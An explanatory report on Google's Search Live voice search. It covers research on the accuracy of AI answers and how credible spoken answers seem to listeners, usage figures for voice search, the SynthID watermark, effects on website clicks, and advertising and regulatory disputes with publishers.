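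Omissions may be a bigger problem in speech. The overviews averaged 283 words, which would take nearly two minutes to say at 150 words a minute. Search Live has to be briefer to hold a conversation, so it probably leaves out more. Someone asking about a medicine can follow up with "Who should not take this?" and then confirm the answer with a pharmacist. NHS Knowledge and Library Services' *Google AI Overviews and AI Mode* similarly found that both products' answers to clinicians' questions were broadly sensible but not specific enough for safe practice.

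Some of these results describe models that Google has replaced. Oumi and Xu and colleagues collected their answers before Gemini 3.5 replaced Gemini 3 as Google's most capable model in May 2026. Agnoli and colleagues tested a later version but don't name it. A newer model's answers won't necessarily be easier to check. When Oumi compared Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 on the same 158 questions, correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while correct answers with full support fell from 52% to 38%.

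The broadest evidence across languages is older and doesn't cover Google Search. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers about the news in 14 languages. An EBU press release (2025) reports significant problems in 45% of all answers and in 76% of Gemini's.

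That 76% includes sourcing problems, so it is not a rate of factual error. The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 72% of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25% of each rival's. Across all four assistants, 20% of answers had major accuracy problems. Google has since replaced the Gemini models of that period, so the study is more useful as evidence that such problems occur in many languages than as a forecast for Search Live.

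### Whether people notice errors they hear

People tend to find the same information more believable when they hear it than when they read it. In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz ran two online experiments with 399 and 398 participants. Some people read short search results, and others heard a smart speaker read the same text. Half of the answers contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf. The researchers also varied whether the answers named a reputable source, a less reputable one or none.

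Participants generally rated the spoken answers as more credible than written ones. Errors and missing sources lowered their ratings less in speech than in text, especially among people with little interest in the topic. Utz suggests this is because people usually assume that the other speaker in a conversation is telling the truth, and because readers can reread a sentence to look for inconsistencies.

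In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of listening from the effect of conversation. Across two experiments, each of 1,222 participants received answers as an encyclopaedia page, as a chatbot typing its reply, or as a recording of a voice assistant. Some answers contradicted themselves, including one that recommended making loud noises near a wolf so that it wouldn't notice you.

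In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones when they listened than when they read the encyclopaedia page. The effect was small, with the combination of format and accuracy explaining about 3% of the remaining variation in credibility ratings in the first experiment and 2% in the second.

In the first of the two experiments, people judged the chatbot's typed answers better than its spoken ones, but in the second there was no clear difference. Reading a Search Live transcript may therefore help less than reading the source web page, although the transcript at least lets the user reread the answer.

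There is much less evidence on whether people check spoken answers less often. In the first experiment, 44 of the 600 people recruited looked up facts online, with no detectable difference in the rate between formats. With so few people checking, the experiment could have missed a real difference. The participants were also paid to rate answers to someone else's questions, so they had little reason to check.

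None of these experiments used Search Live. Participants couldn't ask a follow-up question or tap a link, either of which could make errors easier to catch. Anderl and colleagues expect the effect of conversation to be stronger when people actually talk to an assistant, but they did not test this. IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) reports that Gaiser's doctoral research at the same German institute found that people rarely question what smart speakers tell them. Gaiser thinks interactive checking tools could help, but only if people use them.

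### What links and warnings can do

Search Live shows web links on the screen, which people can use to check an answer. Google warns on the Search Live help page that AI responses may include mistakes. It also says AI Mode may misinterpret web content or miss context, and advises people to confirm important information in more than one place and to ask several versions of a question.

The links are least useful when the user's hands are busy, which is also when Search Live is most convenient. The cyclist has both hands on the pump, hears "seventy" and keeps pumping. A link to the maker's page may be on the screen, but it can't prevent the mistake unless the cyclist stops to read it. If the phone is locked, Google says the user has to unlock it to return to the full screen, although the links remain in the saved transcript.

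Someone who can't look at the screen can ask Search Live to name its source and read out the relevant sentence. This may reveal that the answer came from a forum post or left out a condition. But it isn't an independent check, because the model that may have misread the page is also the one quoting it. For anything costly or dangerous, the user should stop and read the page before acting.

The presence of links is a poor sign of quality. Agnoli and colleagues found that health overviews without citations scored about as well on accuracy and completeness as those with them, at 40.4% and 39.2%. Common Sense Media examined more than 2,100 citations from AI Mode and AI Overviews. It classed 30% as high-quality sources, such as government agencies and universities, while 29% came from platforms like Reddit, Facebook and YouTube. Google displayed them all in the same format, so a user has to look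 at the site names as well as the number of links.

AI Mode sometimes shows only links when Google lacks confidence in an AI answer, but this doesn't guarantee safety either. When a tester typed "I feel like I am a burden to my family", AI Mode returned only links, including some to forums where people discussed suicidal thoughts.

### What the SynthID watermark identifies

Google embeds an inaudible watermark called SynthID in the speech that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live generates. Google's detection software can look for the watermark, which Google designed to survive common changes such as compression and added noise.

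The SynthID watermark is useful when a recording leaves the app. If someone shares a clip and claims that a bicycle mechanic is speaking, finding the watermark would be strong evidence that a Google model produced the voice. Its absence would not prove that the speaker was human, since another company's model may have generated the speech or heavy editing may have damaged the watermark.

The watermark doesn't show whether the words are true, because Search Live's speech would have the same kind of watermark whether it recommended 50 psi or 500 psi.

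## What the release means for voice-first search

In voice-first search, people mainly ask questions and receive answers by speech. The March 2026 release opened spoken search to far more people, but Google's published figures don't show that search moved towards speech. Google counts voice together with images, and more recently with documents, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth came from people talking. In December 2026 Google began adding text and pictures to Search Live's spoken replies, so the feature now relies less on speech alone than it did in March.

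### What would count as evidence

The number of countries shows how many people could use Search Live. To judge whether they did, an outsider would need the number of sessions, the share of new users who came back a month later, and spoken queries as a share of all queries.

Voice's share of searches depends on how Google counts them. If 100 people each type one search and 10 others each ask five questions aloud in a Search Live session, speech accounts for a third of the queries but only 9% of the people. Gadget Hacks points out that Google didn't specify in its earnings remarks whether a follow-up in AI Mode counts as a separate query, or whether it counts voice and image searches on the same basis as typed ones.

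The release gave Google an unusually good chance to measure Search Live's effect on voice search, because users in the United States and India already had it and people in the other countries got it at about the same time. Google could compare the change in the spoken share of AI Mode queries in Indonesia, for example, with the change in the United States over the same months. A larger rise in Indonesia would suggest that Search Live had led people to speak more of their queries. Counting typed searches would show whether the spoken ones replaced them or added to them. Google has not published such a comparison.

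### What Google has published

In early 2026, before the release, Google's *Q4 earnings call* reported that nearly one in six AI Mode queries used voice or images. In the *Q1 2026 earnings call*, about a month after the release, Pichai (2026) listed Search Live among the features Google had launched globally but gave no usage figure.

On the opening day of Google's I/O conference in May, *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* (Mohan, 2026) reported that more than one in six searches used voice or images. In July, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users, but he did not mention Search Live or voice. By October, the share of searches using voice or images had reached one in five, according to Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, but that figure also counts searches that used documents.

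The rise from one in six to one in five is about three percentage points. Some of it may come from PDF uploads, which the earlier figures did not include.

Growth in image searches could explain the rest. Mohan reported that image searches were growing by more than 40% a month, while AI Mode queries as a whole had more than doubled every quarter. If image searches grew by 40% a month for three months while the total doubled, the share of queries with images would grow by 37%. If voice and images each began at 8% of queries and voice stayed there, images would reach 11% and the combined share would be 19%, which Google would probably have called nearly one in five. Google reported "more than one in six", so voice's share may even have fallen. This is only a rough inference, because the May figure covers the United States, the total may have far more than doubled, and Google did not say how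 long the 40% growth lasted.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Google tells advertisers AI search queries now run 3x longer* that Google's Mohan told advertisers one in six searches is multimodal, but the May data behind that figure covered only AI Mode in the United States. Most people who type a few words into Google never enter AI Mode, so the share across all searches could be quite different.

The figures for visual search are larger but don't measure speech. PPC Land notes that Google reported 65% growth in the year to July 2025. That December, Google put annual growth at 70%. By October 2026, it was handling more than 50 billion visual searches a month, according to Abu-Fadel's *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows* (2026). Someone who photographs a pair of shoes and taps a shopping link adds to that total without speaking. A Search Live session with the camera on might count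 as a voice search, a visual search or both.

AI Mode's billion users are equally weak evidence of voice use, since most of them may only type. Google has also been merging AI Overviews and AI Mode into what Pichai calls "one seamless Search experience", so some of these users may only have typed a follow-up under an AI Overview.

A redesign could make Search Live easier to find. *Google's voice search redesign could make its AI search tools easier* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes an August test of a toolbar that combines ordinary voice search, AI Mode, Search Live and song recognition. If Google adopts it, Search Live sessions may rise simply because people who used to tap the microphone would be a swipe away from it.

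### The forecast for 2020

For years, marketing articles repeated a forecast that half of all searches would be spoken by 2020, often crediting the measurement company comScore. The forecast is usually traced to a 2014 Fast Company interview in which Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, predicted that at least half of searches would use speech or images within five years. As others repeated his prediction, they dropped images and changed the date to 2020.

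Sundar Pichai said at Google I/O in May 2016 that 20% of searches in Google's mobile app and on Android devices in the United States were spoken. No comparable figure showed that voice had reached half of searches by 2020.

In 2016, Google reported that voice made up one in five searches on phones. Ten years later, it reports the same share for AI Mode, though that figure also includes images and documents. This doesn't prove that voice use has declined, because people are more likely to talk on phones and AI Mode also runs on computers. But the two figures are hard to reconcile with a rapid move to speech.

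Ng's original forecast, which included images as well as speech, was better than the version that became famous. In March 2025, Google said it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 420 billion a month. Visual searches, at 50 billion a month, would be about 12% of that total. The true share is probably lower, since Pichai reported in October that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years. Speech would have to account for nearly 40% of all searches for speech and images together to reach half.

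### When speech is worth using

Speaking is much faster than typing on a phone. *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages on Touchscreen Phones* (Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues, 2018) reports that people using Baidu's speech software entered English at 153 words a minute, compared with 52 when typing. In Mandarin, the rates were 123 and 43.

Listening is slower than reading. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, while speech at an ordinary pace is about 150. The following estimates use those rates and exclude Google's response time.

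| Task | Speech | Keyboard and screen |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ask a 20-word question | 8 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Take in a 100-word answer | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Total | 48 seconds | 48 seconds |

The two methods take the same time when the answer is about five times as long as the question. Speech is quicker when the answer is shorter than that. Speaking the question and reading the answer takes 33 seconds, which is faster than either method, provided the user can look at the phone.

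Users often can't type because their hands are busy, and then response time hardly matters. Someone with dough on both hands will accept a slow spoken answer because the alternative is to stop and wash, and so will someone holding a shelf against the wall.

Speech can also help people who find typing difficult. Many languages use scripts that are awkward to type on a small keyboard, and some Hindi speakers type in Latin letters instead. Adults who read with difficulty can struggle with both the keyboard and the page of results. Search Live removes the need to type and some of the need to read, though its links still lead to written pages.

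But a speech system may not work well even for people who need one. In *A Comparative Study of Speech and Dialed Input Voice Interfaces in Rural India*, Patel, Agarwal and colleagues (2009) asked 45 people in Gujarat to use a telephone information service by speaking or by pressing number keys. People completed more tasks with the keys, and the advantage was especially clear among those with less than an eighth-grade education. Speech recognition has improved enormously since then, but error rates in several Indian languages are still high enough that the result remains relevant.

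For blind users the gain can be larger. In *Exploring the Use of Speech Input by Blind People on Mobile Devices*, Azenkot and Lee (2013) found that eight blind participants entered text almost five times as fast by speech as with an on-screen keyboard, though they spent about 80% of their time using speech on correcting the text. Search Live may avoid much of this work, because a user can say "No, I meant the other one" and carry on. The camera is harder to use for someone who can't see whether the object is in the frame.

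Using voice search in public is a problem for almost everyone. Moorthy and Vu (2015), in *Privacy Concerns for Use of Voice Activated Personal Assistant in the Public Space*, found that people were more reluctant to give private information to a phone assistant in public, where others might overhear. Someone on a train can easily type a question about a rash, but if they ask it aloud, other passengers can hear the question even if headphones keep the answer private.

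Comparisons are also hard to follow in speech, because a listener has to remember the first of five washing machines while hearing about the fifth. Trippas, Spina and colleagues (2015) tested summaries of search results in text and in audio. People preferred longer summaries in text. In audio, they preferred shorter ones for simple queries but had no clear preference for queries with several aspects. Shortening a spoken answer helps someone who wants a single fact but does little for someone comparing options.

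### Replies on the screen

The move to Gemini 4 Live in December partly solves this problem. Schwartz quotes Google's promise of "glanceable visual responses generated in real time alongside the audio response". Search Live chooses text and visuals to suit the question.

Search Live has always shown links, but it now also shows part of the answer on screen during the conversation. Someone choosing between washing machines can ask aloud, look at a table, and then ask which model is quietest.

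Google seems to have found speech more useful for asking questions than for answering them, which fits the timings above, where a spoken question and a written answer are the fastest combination. Visual replies may instead make people speak more, because they no longer have to leave the conversation to read something. The visuals were still rolling out worldwide in early December, so there is no usage evidence to show which is right.

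The change could also make Search Live worse for blind users and cooks with busy hands if spoken replies become shorter because the details are on the screen. Google could prevent this by letting users ask to hear all the details.

Voice-first search may suit devices without a keyboard better than it suits phones. The announcement *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) includes intelligent eyewear. Someone wearing glasses with a camera doesn't have to hold up a phone and can't easily type, so they have more reason to speak.

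Google's rivals have also combined speech with screens. In November 2025 OpenAI moved ChatGPT's voice mode into the ordinary chat window, where users could read the reply and see images or maps while they listened. Amazon's Alexa+, announced in February 2025, is closer to a household assistant than to a search engine. It runs on smart speakers as well as devices with displays, so people can ask it questions at home without a phone to hand. Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Gemini models would support a new version of Siri. People may therefore use Google's technology by voice more often without opening Search Live.

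### What happens to clicks

Websites depend on people following links, and people have much less reason to do so when an answer satisfies them. The available measurements of this effect cover AI Overviews, not Search Live.

The best-known study comes from the Pew Research Center, which recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary result 8% of the time, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked a link inside the summary 1% of the time.

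In 1,000 searches with a summary, about 80 would lead to a click on an ordinary result and 10 to a click on a source in the summary. At most 90 would therefore send someone to a website, at least 40% fewer than the roughly 150 in 1,000 searches without a summary.

The effect on all searches is smaller because about 82% of those in the study had no summary. Out of 1,000 ordinary searches, the 180 with a summary would produce about 14 clicks on ordinary results and the 820 without one would produce about 123, for a total of 137. That is 13 fewer than if every search had the higher click rate of those without a summary. If half of all searches had a summary, the loss would grow to 35 clicks.

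These sums depend on the summaries having caused the difference. EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* notes that Pew did not establish this. Google is more likely to show a summary for a question such as "why is the sky blue", where many people would have read the short extract under the first result and left anyway. Google called the study's method flawed and its searches unrepresentative.

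Later work by marketing companies tried to account for this by tracking similar searches over time. Seer Interactive found in 2025 that the click rate on unpaid results had fallen from 1.76% to 0.61% for informational queries with an AI Overview. But the rate for queries without an overview had also fallen, by 41%, so something else was reducing clicks as well. Ahrefs, which sells search analysis software, compared keywords with and without overviews and estimated in early 2026 that an overview cut clicks on the top result by 58%. Both companies have customers who worry about lost traffic, though their estimates, like Pew's, link overviews to fewer clicks.

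Search Live could produce even fewer clicks, because its users often can't touch the phone and a spoken answer lets them finish without looking at the screen. But a person who starts a conversation may care more about the subject than someone typing a quick question, and may open several links at the end. PPC Land called the effect on clicks an open question when Google announced the worldwide release. The visual replies make the effect harder to predict, because they put useful information next to the links and may give users less reason to open them.

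### What a site owner can see

Search Console is Google's free tool that shows website owners how often their pages appear in Search and how often people click them. Google confirmed in June 2025 that the tool's totals included AI Mode. But Google mixed those figures with the ones for ordinary web search, and Search Engine Land's *Google expands AI Mode beyond English* warned in September 2025 that this would make the data "super messy".

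For example, a recipe site might appear 1,000 times in ordinary search and get 50 clicks, a rate of 5%. The next month, its ordinary search figures stay the same, but it also appears 400 times in AI Mode and gets 4 clicks there. Its combined rate falls to 3.9%, even though it has gained four visitors. An owner who looked only at the percentage might rewrite pages that were doing well.

According to Google's guidance, Search Console treats each follow-up in AI Mode as a new query, so one long conversation can give a page several appearances. Google hasn't defined its public totals in the same detail, so a site owner can't safely compare them with Search Console figures.

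Voice searches are harder to isolate than AI Mode searches. Search Console's established search types separate web, image, video and news results, but they don't show whether someone spoke or typed. Long, conversational queries aren't a reliable clue, because people type long questions into AI Mode too. A business that wants to know whether Search Live brings in customers would learn more by asking a sample of them how they found the business.

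Local businesses may also gain or lose customers without seeing it in their website traffic. PPC Land notes that when someone points a camera at a business's premises, Search Live may draw on its Google Business Profile, the listing that holds its address and opening hours. That person may become a customer without ever visiting the website, or may be turned away by incorrect hours in the listing.

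### Advertising

Google earns most of its search revenue from advertisements, and AI Mode still brings in less per search than ordinary results do. *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google told investors this on its October 2026 earnings call. Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.6% the next day, their worst day since the company began trading in 2004. Search revenue growth slowed to 12% in the third quarter, from 19% and 17% in the first two, which probably contributed to the fall.

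At the same time, Google was expanding advertising in AI Mode. Sood (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that ads were coming to ten more countries, including India, Canada and Nigeria. Schwartz (2026) added in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* that Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom were due to follow before the end of the year.

In the United States, Google also introduced ads after follow-up questions. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*, describes a conversation on 6 November in which sponsored phones and phone cases appeared after two separate turns. American advertisers can't opt out of these placements. Google doesn't report results for each turn, so advertisers can't tell whether the first question or the fourth produced a sale.

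Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors on a call that people click sponsored product listings in AI Mode about as often as unpaid ones. Abu-Fadel notes that the reporting on the call gave no figures to support this.

None of these announcements describes an ad inside a Search Live conversation. The ad formats they describe, such as a row of sponsored phones, need a screen. A spoken ad would be harder to accept, since it would delay the answer and the listener couldn't glance past it. It would also need a spoken label as clear as the written ones Google promises in AI Mode.

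Search Live's new visual replies would suit sponsored listings much better than spoken replies alone. Advertisers already pay to appear beside results like product comparisons. Google has not announced such ads, and there are good reasons for the visuals unrelated to revenue. Still, Google earns less from AI Mode than from ordinary search, so it has little incentive to move people to answers without a screen.

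### Publishers and regulators

Publishers object that Google uses their work to write answers that keep readers from visiting their sites, and that they have no real way to refuse. A publisher can block Google from showing extracts of its pages, but this also removes them from ordinary search results, which makes people less likely to click. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google over AI Overviews in September 2025.

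Google replies that AI brings more searches and better visits. In August 2025 its head of Search, Liz Reid, wrote that total clicks from unpaid results were roughly stable from year to year and that more of them were "quality clicks", after which people didn't quickly return to Google. She did not publish the underlying data. In July 2026 Pichai said that Google's AI features were sending "billions of clicks" to websites every week.

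Billions of clicks could amount to only a few per user. AI Overviews alone had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June, so three billion clicks a week would be little more than one each. The figure also doesn't show how many clicks the same searches would have produced without AI, which is what publishers want to know. Google's claim and the publishers' can both be true, because total clicks may hold steady while news sites lose clicks and shops or forums gain them.

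The European Commission took up the complaints before Search Live's worldwide release, opening a formal antitrust investigation on 9 December 2025. It is examining whether Google used publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them appropriately and without letting them refuse that use while still appearing in Search.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search in October 2025, which allows the regulator to set rules for the company. In January 2026, the regulator proposed that publishers be able to keep their content out of Google's AI search features. Google replied that it was exploring controls that would let sites opt out of those features specifically.

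The British designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. Search Live runs inside AI Mode, so rules for AI Mode would presumably apply to it but not to Gemini Live. A publisher could then withdraw an article from spoken answers in the Google app, but Gemini Live could still read out its contents on the same phone.
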